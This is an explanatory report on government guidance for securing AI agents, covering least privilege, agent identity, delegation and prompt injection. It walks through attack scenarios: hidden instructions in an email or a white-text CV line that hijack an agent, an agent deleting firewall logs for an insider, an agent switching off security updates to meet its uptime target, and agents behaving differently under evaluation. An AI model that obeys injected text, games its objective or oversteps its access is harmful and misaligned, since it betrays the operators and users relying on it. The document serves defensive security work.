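# How signals intelligence and cyber security agencies set security norms for AI agents

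## The agencies, their earlier AI guidance, and what an AI agent is

National cyber security agencies are government bodies that advise ministries, companies and the public on protecting computer systems and help them recover from attacks. Since 2023 a group of these agencies, most of them from English-speaking countries, has published joint guidance on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the group turned to AI agents, systems in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. The guidance creates no legal duty by itself. Several of the agencies are part of signals intelligence agencies, state bodies that collect intelligence from communications and electronic systems.

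### What an AI agent consists of

An office worker might ask the AI assistant that manages her email and calendar to find an hour next week to meet the three people from the supplier, and to book it.

The assistant's core is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a calendar on its own, so ordinary code, called planning software, connects it to tools. The planning software sends the model her request and a list of tools, such as one that searches a calendar and one that sends a message. The model responds with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The planning software runs that tool, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model for the next step. A simple booking might take ten rounds: read her calendar, write to the suppliers, read the replies, find that one of them is away on Tuesday, try Thursday, book the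 room.

Most agents also have a memory, stored notes that the planning software feeds back to the model in later sessions (for example, that she never takes meetings on Friday afternoons). Every agent also has access rights. The messaging tool works only because somebody gave it a credential for her mailbox. If the administrator gave the assistant access to every mailbox in the firm because that was simpler, its mistakes could affect any of them.

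The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies on using agents, gives nearly the same list of parts: the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the permissions that let the system act. It contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text, images or video for a person to use. Among an agent's distinguishing features, it names the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives". In the office example, the worker never said which day she preferred, or whether the assistant could move another meeting to make room, and the agent fills such gaps itself. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a job.

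The difference between a chatbot and an agent is one of degree. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers, for example, already has a tool and a loop. For security, the useful question is what the system can change and whose credentials it uses.

### Who writes the guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the US defence department. It describes its field as cryptology, in which it includes both foreign signals intelligence and cyber security products and services. It has special authority over national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence, military or classified work.

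Its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have a different arrangement with a similar result. Each runs a public-facing cyber security centre inside its signals intelligence agency:

- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) is part of the Australian Signals Directorate.
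- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is part of the Communications Security Establishment.
- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau.

All five bodies thus share a roof with people whose work is to get into foreign systems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not a signals intelligence agency. Its job is to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) comes under the interior ministry, although it grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service, from which it separated in 1991. France's ANSSI reports to the prime minister through the secretariat for defence and national security, and other bodies handle France's offensive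 cyber work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary, and has no intelligence role. It also houses the US government's centre for testing new AI models.

These agencies usually publish AI guidance jointly. One or two draft a document and others "co-seal" it by adding their names and logos. The logos don't show who wrote which line, but the mix of agencies is still informative. Of the six agencies behind *Careful adoption*, all except CISA are part of a signals intelligence service.

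### The documents of 2023 to 2025

The joint work on AI began with guidelines that CISA and the UK's NCSC released in November 2023. CISA said that 23 organisations had endorsed the guidelines and that they covered all types of AI system, not just the most advanced models. Three later documents contributed most to the guidance on agents. The last of them covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

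| Document | Date | Authors | Audience | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | November 2023 | UK NCSC and CISA, with 23 co-sealing organisations | Providers of AI systems, whether they run their own model or build on someone else's | Build security in from the design stage and take responsibility for how secure customers end up |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | NSA, with CISA and other US and international partners | Organisations that run AI systems built by others | Harden the environment around the model, protect the model itself and monitor its use |
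| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | NSA, CISA and the FBI, with the Australian, New Zealand and UK centres | Organisations that train or operate AI systems | Know where data comes from and protect it against tampering |
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | December 2025 | CISA and the ACSC, with US, Canadian, German, Dutch, New Zealand and UK partners | Operators of critical infrastructure | Ask first whether AI belongs in the plant, then keep human oversight and failsafes |

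CISA also lists shorter pieces from the same period, including an Australian-led introduction to AI threats and a playbook that asks AI companies to share security information voluntarily.

The guidance on development, deployment and data treats the AI system mainly as something valuable that an attacker might steal, corrupt or trick. An attacker might copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, or slip false examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The recommended defences are those a security team would use for a valuable database, such as locking down the servers, signing the data and watching the logs.

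The earlier guidance did address what AI systems might do. The 2023 guidelines told developers to restrict the actions that an AI component could trigger, such as changing files, but actions were a minor topic in the general guidance. The guidance on operational technology made them more prominent, giving at least as much weight to what AI might do to a plant as to what an attacker might do to the AI, but it covered only that setting.

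With an agent, they are the main concern. Suppose the office assistant reads an incoming email containing a hidden instruction to forward the worker's contracts to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The operator could have fully protected the model from theft and its training data from tampering and still lost the contracts, because the attacker used access that the agent legitimately had.

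An agent can cause harm without an attacker. *Careful adoption* gives the example of an agent whose task is to keep a system running as much as possible. It switches off security updates because they force a restart, which meets its target but leaves the system vulnerable. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become the next one's input, and the agencies warn that failures can spread this way through a whole system.

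In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a new discipline. They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on the same hardware, use the same networks and face many of the same threats. This approach has merit because security teams already know how to limit an account's permissions, keep logs and respond to a break-in, and a separate AI regime would probably leave gaps where it met the existing framework.

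The same guidance also supports the other side. It acknowledges that tools and standards for securing agents are immature, and that rules made for human staff do not always carry over. It also warns that LLM-based agents may behave differently while they are being evaluated. This is a problem for the IT view, because a security team that tests a new payroll program assumes it will run next month as it ran in the test. If that assumption fails for agents, passing a test is weaker evidence of later behaviour than it is for other software, and security depends more on limits that hold whatever the model does.

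### Warnings about attackers' agents

Cyber agencies also publish documents about AI agents that belong to attackers. These are easy to confuse with the guidance on using agents, but they are also meant for readers who have no AI of their own.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, issued on 30 November 2026, names five toolkits (ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI) in which LLM-driven agents carry out stages of a cyber attack. By then, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such toolkits at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

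The central judgement in the alert is that these toolkits change neither the techniques that attackers use nor the weaknesses they aim at. They add speed and scale, so that an attacker can try more organisations and more routes into each. CISA's advice is accordingly familiar:

- take systems off the public internet where possible
- install security updates promptly, the riskiest flaws first
- require login methods that survive phishing
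- divide networks so that an intruder cannot roam
- keep logs where the intruder cannot alter them

A few items do address automation. CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity and to decide in advance who may carry out which containment steps. The Canadian Cyber Centre contributed to the alert, and the UK's NCSC has published a parallel one.

Practitioners were divided on whether this is enough. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), John Strand of Black Hills Information Security approves of the government issuing warnings, as a weather station does, and leaving the response to organisations. Harry Thomas of Frenos thinks the warning came late. He points to the person at a small water utility who gets it at two in the morning and has to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water. His complaint is about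 a lack of staff and money, which alerts don't provide.

Both kinds of document recommend least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and this is where readers are most likely to confuse them. CISA's alert applies the rule to the accounts and machines that an intruder's agent might take over, while *Careful adoption* applies it to the organisation's own agent. The two cases can overlap, because an attacker who hijacks a company's agent gains an attacking agent that is already inside the company's systems and has valid credentials. Even so, the November alert gives a firm very little guidance on running its own agent.

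### "Super intelligence" and the renamed centres

CISA's alert uses "super intelligence (SI) agents" to mean AI agents, not a more powerful kind of agent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order "to replace the term" artificial intelligence with super intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains the legal effect in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Federal agencies are to use the new term from now on in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one. The order's definition of SI incorporates the definition of AI already in federal law, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The order also starts work on a new statutory definition, so the meaning may change.

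The choice of "super intelligence" is unfortunate because the phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. In the research literature it usually means a system that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. In a US government document from late 2026, SI simply means AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate. Wiley Rein's lawyers also see a practical risk that federal wording will drift away from that of international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. *Careful adoption*, which two US agencies co-wrote, still uses the term "agentic AI".

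NIST adapted quickly. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), a long-standing overview of its AI work, has a revision date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. Two centres that appear repeatedly in the guidance also changed their names.

The NSA set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023, and the center led the work on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The NSA later renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center and was using the new name by 20 October 2026, when it announced joint guidance on incidents during AI training and testing.

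NIST's testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) still used that name on 20 July 2026. By 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The September order probably caused both changes, though the exact days are uncertain.

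Staffing and structure are changing as well as names. Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although the centre's name appears on the joint guidance of 20 October. The NSA is also reorganising. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that separate centres for cyber security and for AI will replace parts of the old structure, and that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was undecided. The NSA's website lists the Super Intelligence Security Center under the Collaboration Center.

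## Limiting what an agent can reach: least privilege and agent identity

The main Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, came out on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build, sell or run LLM-based agents. The agencies emphasise access most, because an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

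### The five kinds of risk and the four stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five kinds and give a scenario for each:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when someone steals or imitates its credentials.
- Design and configuration risks enter before the agent starts work, for instance through a third-party component whose access nobody reviewed.
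- Behaviour risks cover an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misleads its operators or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. In the agencies' scenario, a small planning flaw makes agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until resources run short, and other agents then accept invented results as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why the system acted. If planning, retrieval and execution agents each contributed to a wrong payment, the evidence lies in fragments across several logs.

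The kinds of risk overlap a good deal. For example, the scenario for design risks, about a customer support agent, also involves excessive privileges. The list is probably more useful as a checklist for reviewers than as a theory of how agents fail.

The advice follows the life of an agent, with different readers in mind at each stage.

| Stage | Main readers | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
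| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity, rank its instructions by priority, build in points where a person can interrupt, and overlap several defences |
| Develop | Developers and vendors | Test the agent against attacks and at different levels of autonomy, log its actions, keep a way to roll back, and allow only verified tools |
| Deploy | Vendors and operators | Model the threats, start with little access and add more in phases, make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain, and isolate it |
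| Operate | Vendors and operators | Monitor internal steps as well as outputs, require human approval for high-impact actions, and check identity and authorisation on every request |

The four stages contain more than a hundred recommendations, in no order of priority, so a small firm would have trouble knowing where to start. The advice on access is also scattered. Identity comes under design, and most of the advice on authorisation comes under operation. The ban on agents changing their own privileges is in the development stage, under third-party components, and short-lived credentials appear in an appendix of things to do before introducing any agent. These measures depend on one another, so a firm that adopts only one gets much less protection than it might expect.

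### Least privilege for a program that chooses its own steps

Least privilege is decades older than AI agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder with formalising it in 1975. The rule is clear for an ordinary program, though tedious to apply. For example, if a payroll program reads a table of hours and writes a payment file, its developer can list those two needs before release because they are in the code.

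An agent's developer can't list in advance everything the agent will need to access, because that depends on what somebody asks it to do next. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, an LLM in effect represents all possible programs at once, because the same model can perform many different functions. The easy solution is to grant everything that any request might require. The paper found that this is the usual practice, and that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task calls for them. Bitkom's *Security of AI Agents* (2025), a white paper from the German digital industry association, describes commercial pressure to grant broad access, because agents need far-reaching access to company data and systems to be productive. It adds that agents quickly get too much access when rights are granted carelessly.

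Least privilege has to depend on the agent's task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the minimum access that the agent's current task and context require, with a scope that changes as the task develops. Any increase needs explicit authorisation, and the agent can't inherit it from broad permissions set at deployment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the rule into five levels. The office assistant that books a meeting with a supplier can illustrate them:

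- Tool inventory: the assistant sees the calendar and messaging tools, but not the expenses tool.
- Invocation: it may send a message only at a step that calls for one.
- Argument: the message may go to the three people from the supplier and nobody else.
- Data: the calendar returns free and busy times, without the titles of the worker's other meetings.
- Delegation: a sub-agent that looks for a room gets access to the room system alone.

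Suppose a procurement agent connects to four systems (a ledger, a mailbox, a contract store and a supplier register), and each offers five operations. The agent can then perform 20 operations. Its task today is to check one invoice against its contract and ask the supplier about a discrepancy, which takes three operations: reading the invoice, reading the contract and sending a message. The task doesn't need the other 17 operations (85%), but anyone who hijacks the agent can use them.

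Fraud usually takes more than one operation, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of operations. An agent with twenty operations can perform 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different operations, while an agent with three can perform 3 × 2 = 6. In this example, only the agent with twenty can change a supplier's bank details and then approve a payment.

An agent limited to three operations can still leak the whole contract store if two of them let it read any contract and send a message to any address. The operator also has to restrict the arguments to these operations, so that the agent can read only the contract and write only to the supplier involved in its task.

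### Why a check at start-up fails

Many systems check a program's permissions when it starts and then store the result. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a stored "allow" decision that is out of date. In their scenario, a customer support agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on its stored authorisations, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

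The original decision may have been reasonable. At nine in the morning the component was sound and the agent had a legitimate reason to open accounts. By the afternoon an attacker controlled the component, but nothing prompted the system to recheck the decision.

This weakness affects ordinary software too, but it is worse for agents. A conventional program with permission to delete records will do so only where its code contains that instruction. An agent with the same permission might delete records at any step, because of a misunderstanding or a sentence in a document it has just read. The start-up check approves a set of possible actions before anyone, including the developer, knows which ones the agent will attempt.

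### How the controls fit together

The agencies want each agent to be a distinct "principal", which means that the security system recognises it as separate from every other party, and to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent, or the service that runs it, keeps a private key, and a certificate from an authority that the organisation trusts ties the matching public key to that agent. To prove its identity, the agent signs fresh data with the private key, and the other side checks the signature with the public key. If ten agents shared a password instead, a log entry made with it could come from any of them, and cancelling the password would stop them all.

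The agencies recommend mutual TLS for connections. TLS protects ordinary web traffic, where usually only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both ends do. The agencies overstate what this achieves when they say it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Both ends share the session keys, so a recording of the traffic doesn't prove to an outsider which end wrote a message. Signed commands do provide that proof, and the agencies recommend them too.

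Agent identities are only useful if someone tracks which ones should exist, so the organisation keeps a registry that ties each agent to an authorised role. The system refuses any agent or key missing from the registry, and administrators regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison should reveal, for example, a forgotten pilot project that still has access to the mailroom.

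The appendix tells organisations to replace long-lived secrets for particular systems with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to limit each one to exact resources, operations and times. An agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. A stolen credential that expires after ten minutes can be used for ten minutes at most, whereas a permanent key might work for years. Expiry helps much less against an attacker who controls the running agent, because the agent will use its genuine identity to request a new credential.

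Each request therefore needs a fresh authorisation check. Before a tool acts, it sends a query to a central policy decision point, a service that allows or denies the request. The query might be whether procurement agent 14 may change the bank details in contract 302 while working on invoice 9981. The agencies also ask for a new cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, and for attestation, in which the agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation would detect a replaced program but not an agent misled by a document, because that agent's code and model would be unchanged.

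Checking access afresh for each request doesn't fix a rule that is too broad. If the decision point's rule is "procurement agents may edit contracts", every check will approve a procurement agent's edit, even when its task doesn't require one. The query has to include the task and the person the agent is acting for.

Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. *Empirical Evaluation* argues that an LLM agent cannot be trusted to decide its own scope, so the surrounding orchestration software and the credential service should set it. Otherwise an attacker who hijacks the agent can have it approve the access he wants, and the other controls will enforce that decision.

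### From a compromised tool to a fraudulent payment

In the agencies' best worked example, an organisation deploys an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses crafted requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs show the activity as that of a trusted agent.

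The agencies call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that is tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks it. Their scenario for behaviour risks is a simpler example, in which a software update agent can write anywhere in the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do but the insider does not.

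Suppose the compromised procurement tool looks up suppliers' addresses, and the attacker wants the next payment to go to his own account. Different controls apply at different steps.

| Step in the fraud | Control | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker compromises the address tool | Allow list of verified tools and versions | Stops a swapped or unknown version, but misses a flaw in an approved one |
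| The tool returns text that steers the agent | Validation of tool responses | Catches some hidden instructions |
| The agent opens the supplier's contract to edit it | Short-lived credential for this task only | Stops the edit, because checking an invoice requires only reading |
| The agent requests wider access | Ban on changing its own privileges | Sends the request to a person or an outside service |
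| The agent submits a payment to the new account | Fresh check against the task and the supplier's record | Stops the payment if the rule compares account numbers |
| The agent approves the payment | Separate roles and human approval | Stops the agent from completing the fraud alone |
| Other agents act on the false approval | Authentication and validation at each handoff | Limits the spread if the receiving agent checks the content too |
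| The logs look normal | Individual identity, and logs that the agent cannot alter | Lets investigators trace the actions afterwards |

Agent identity, which takes up much of the technical advice, does little to stop this fraud. It would stop an impostor, but here every request comes from the real procurement agent, which has a valid certificate and an entry in the registry. In this case, identity mainly helps investigators establish afterwards which agent acted. It also lets an administrator shut off that agent without stopping the others.

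The agencies describe the agent's privileges as excessive, but approving purchases is its job, so trimming its access to match its role would still leave it able to approve payments. The fraud becomes hard only when the limits apply to the individual task (this invoice, this amount, the account already on file) or when another agent or a person must also approve the payment. *Careful adoption* contains both ideas. It recommends dividing work among roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Approval by agents alone is the weaker safeguard, since copies of the same model may well make the same mistake when they read the same false supplier record.

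### The German and French paper on zero trust

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI had already approached the problem through zero trust, a security design that checks every request, wherever it comes from, and assumes that part of the system is already compromised. In its general guide, ANSSI describes a model that repeatedly assesses who is asking, the circumstances (including the security of the computer in use) and how critical the resource is. It adds that zero trust is neither a new technology nor an all-in-one product.

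The joint paper first appeared in August 2025, almost nine months before the Five Eyes guidance, *Careful adoption*. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* and its overview page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* both list *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* under 11 August 2025. A register of public AI policies kept by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes also dates the paper to 2025 and records one update. ANSSI's web page of the same title (2026), which introduces the paper, bears the date 12 May 2026, eleven days after *Careful adoption*, but that date probably marks an update or a new web page.

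According to the university's register, the paper is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", is voluntary, and is meant for system architects, operators and authorities in both countries. All six of its principles have counterparts in *Careful adoption*, though *Careful adoption* does not always give them the same weight.

| BSI and ANSSI principle | Nearest advice in *Careful adoption* | Main difference |
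|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | One identity per agent, minimum privileges, a check on each request | The Five Eyes agencies name mechanisms such as certificates and mutual TLS, while BSI and ANSSI prescribe no specific technology |
| Input and output restrictions | Validation of inputs, outputs and tool responses | Similar aim, though the Five Eyes agencies say outright that input controls are only a partial remedy |
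| Sandboxing | Isolated test environments, then separation of agents in live use | The Five Eyes agencies spread the advice over two stages |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Continuous monitoring, protected logs, human approval | Both want people to supervise critical decisions |
| Threat intelligence | Shared information about attacks on agents | The Five Eyes agencies treat it mostly as work for the future |
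| Awareness | One line on AI literacy, under governance | BSI and ANSSI make it a principle of its own |

*Careful adoption* has separate headings for third-party components and phased deployment, but neither is among the six principles. The agencies also seem to start from different risks. The register lists evasion (inputs designed to mislead a model), poisoning and privacy attacks as the risks that BSI and ANSSI want to reduce, and all three involve an attacker. The Five Eyes agencies cover both attacks and harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent reaches its goal through a shortcut that weakens security.

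The two documents agree on access, and ANSSI's summary puts limits on access rights first among its recommendations. Two groups of agencies, one mostly inside signals intelligence services and the other outside them, gave much the same advice. Their advice was not fully independent, because both groups drew on zero trust, which security specialists had developed long before for ordinary networks.

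### Assistants that need broad access

Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent that does one narrow thing, but harder to apply to coding and email assistants because much of their value comes from wide access.

A coding assistant asked to fix a failing test first needs to read the code and run the test. If it finds that the fault lies in an outdated library, it also needs internet access to fetch a new version. If the new version changes a database query, the assistant needs a test database too. Neither of these later needs was foreseeable from the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how the authority a task requires may change as the work reveals new subgoals, and how a fixed set of permissions that covers every supported task will often exceed what any one task needs.

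Asking the user each time may be a weak remedy. The same paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been sensible, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. But it suggests that a prompt seldom stops anything, and a user who has approved fifty requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

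Some agents also use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites tests of 11 LLM agents covering 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have sufficed. An operator who offers both a read-only and a full-access tool can't count on the agent to pick the read-only one.

Many coding assistants use a command line, which appears in the tool inventory as a single tool but can do almost anything the computer allows. Removing other tools achieves little while that one remains. The limits then have to come from a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. The Singapore Consensus assigns sandboxing to cloud platforms and says organisations that deploy agents should avoid giving them excessive access to the host computer.

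Researchers have tried several ways to derive an agent's permissions from its task, and the methods differ mainly in when they set those permissions. *Empirical Evaluation* proposes a classifier that reads the task description and predicts the full set of permissions before work begins. An agent that is compromised partway through cannot influence this decision, because a separate component has already made it. But deciding in advance also means that the classifier cannot foresee surprises such as the outdated library. Conseca, an earlier system that the paper discusses, generates a policy each time the agent attempts an action. It handles surprises better, but it makes more of its decisions after hostile text may have reached the agent.

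Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, try to get both advantages by asking where each piece of information came from. A user's explicit request may determine the recipient of an email, but text extracted from a document may not. In their system, IntentCap, an LLM writes short-lived grants, and a conventional rule-based program checks them before any action takes effect. The design seems right in principle, because the final check doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But the LLM still has to interpret what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures* warns that, in systems of this type, a task description can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader scope than the user intended.

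For an email assistant, the most useful distinction is between reading and sending. A worker who asks "what have we promised this supplier?" can't say in advance which messages matter, and a search limited to the supplier's emails would miss the internal ones. The assistant may therefore need to read widely, but it rarely needs broad permission to send, so it could prepare a draft for the worker to send. This approach fits the agencies' examples of excessive access, which are a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

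Separating the two doesn't remove all the danger. An assistant that has read the whole mailbox and can open web pages may leak a secret in the address of a page it requests, so the operator has to treat every route out of the system as a form of sending. At some point these restrictions make the assistant less useful, a trade-off that the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) openly accepts. It wants systems to check that each action stays within the agent's authority, but without constraining agents so much that they become ineffective. How much to restrict an agent is a business decision. The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk work for now, which avoids the hardest cases.

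### Chains of agents

Delegation multiplies the confused deputy problem. Suppose a research agent can only read public documents, while a finance agent can perform all 20 operations in the earlier count. If the finance agent trusts whatever the research agent sends, an attacker who controls the research agent can use the finance agent's permissions. The agencies describe the same effect, in which a compromise of agent B can affect agent A and others when A fully trusts B.

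One remedy is to let authority shrink at every handoff. A sub-agent's access should be no more than the overlap of three sets:

access of sub-agent ⊆ access of the person who asked ∩ access of the delegating agent ∩ needs of the subtask

If the person may perform eight of the 20 operations, the main agent holds three of those for the task, and the subtask needs one, then the sub-agent gets only that one and can pass on no others. Under this rule, permissions cannot accumulate along a chain of agents. The research agent also gains no permissions by asking the finance agent for help, because the finance agent must act with the authority behind the request rather than its own.

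For this to work, information about the original request has to pass along the whole chain. The agencies therefore ask for delegations that expire and for recorded "grant chains" that show who passed which rights to whom. They presumably mean that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, although their ban on "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers", read literally, would allow an unapproved delegation that had a timer.

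The registry is harder to adapt. An agent might create a sub-agent that exists for forty seconds, which is too short for an administrator to review it. If the sub-agent uses its parent's credentials, the organisation loses the separate identity that the agencies want. If the parent can register new agents automatically, an attacker who hijacks it can register as many as they like. The most plausible compromise is a separate service that issues temporary identities, with a fixed maximum number per task and no more access than the parent has. The agencies do not work through this case, although they warn that chains of delegation may be invisible to operators.

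The Singapore Consensus goes further and recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. This is compatible with *Careful adoption*, which ties identities to authorised roles, because a role can set the limits of an agent's permissions and the current task can narrow them further. The appendix to *Careful adoption* supports this reading, since it recommends privileges that change with each subtask and expire when the subtask ends.

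### Which controls are ready

The mature controls are those that treat an agent like any other software. Organisations have long used certificates, mutual TLS, role-based permissions, network separation and expiring access tokens to connect servers and cloud services, and zero trust networks already use central policy decision points. A competent security team can set all of these up for an agent now, though older business systems may accept only a password or a permanent key, and connecting those systems can take a lot of work.

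Controls that depend on understanding the task are much less developed. When *Systems Security Foundations* appeared in December 2025, AI providers were advising users to switch on tools only as they needed them, a manual form of least privilege. The paper reported progress on automatic enforcement for agents whose tools have clearly defined meanings, but a command line isn't one of those tools. IntentCap and the task classifier come from research papers, as does *SkillScope* (2026), which looks for unnecessary privileges in agent "skills" (add-on packages that teach an agent new jobs) and allows a risky action only when the user's current task requires it.

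Buyers also lack a good way to compare such systems. *Authorization Architectures* finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege in agents and argues that the share of attacks prevented is too narrow a measure. If a system blocked every attack but refused half of all legitimate requests, users would soon turn it off. The paper recommends that evaluations also cover wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of the audit trail.

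Several other recommendations in *Careful adoption* are further from routine use. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't verify which model weights are running, so it can attest its own planning software but not the whole agent. The agencies also recommend reputation scores for agents, but a good score might not reflect that an attacker hijacked the agent a minute ago.

A BSI spokesperson said the agency was developing security criteria and best practices for agents, according to an undated osna.fm report, *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*. In the meantime, the BSI advised that only IT experts should use OpenClaw, an agent that can hold a standing set of its user's credentials.

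## Prompt injection and the protocols that connect agents to tools

Limits on access determine how much damage an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. Prompt injection is one of the main ways to mislead an agent, as in the email that made the office assistant forward contracts. Agents are especially exposed because they read so much text written by outsiders and can act on it.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

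An LLM reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. At each step of a task, the planning software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts which token should come next, adds it and predicts again. A developer can put labels around a document to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, so they influence the prediction without preventing the document from influencing it.

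*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to natural language. A database command has a grammar that lets a program separate the command from the values in it, but ordinary English has no such marking. "Please send the contract to Anna" is an instruction if the user typed it, and data if it appears in an email that the user wants summarised. The paper cites measurements in which neither careful prompting nor extra training reliably taught models to distinguish instructions from data.

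A blanket rule against obeying documents wouldn't work either, because users sometimes want an agent to obey them. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to follow the set-up steps in a file.

Suppose a recruiter's agent can read applications and send interview invitations. An applicant adds a line to his CV, in white text on a white page, telling the system to approve him. The recruiter can't see the line, but the agent's file tool extracts it with the rest of the text, and the planning software adds all of it to the model's input. The model then predicts the next step from input that contains both the recruiter's criteria and the applicant's line. If it follows the applicant's line, it names the invitation tool and fills in his address. The planning software runs the tool with the recruiter's credentials, as it would for any candidate. The agent then presents a shortlist with no sign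 of the hidden line.

David C uses a similar example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 on the website of the UK's NCSC. Specialists call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something that it will later process.

### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, noticed that many security professionals took prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old.

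SQL is a language for database commands. If a website looks up customers by name and puts whatever a visitor types straight into the command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so it treats the visitor's text as a name to look up, even if that text contains SQL.

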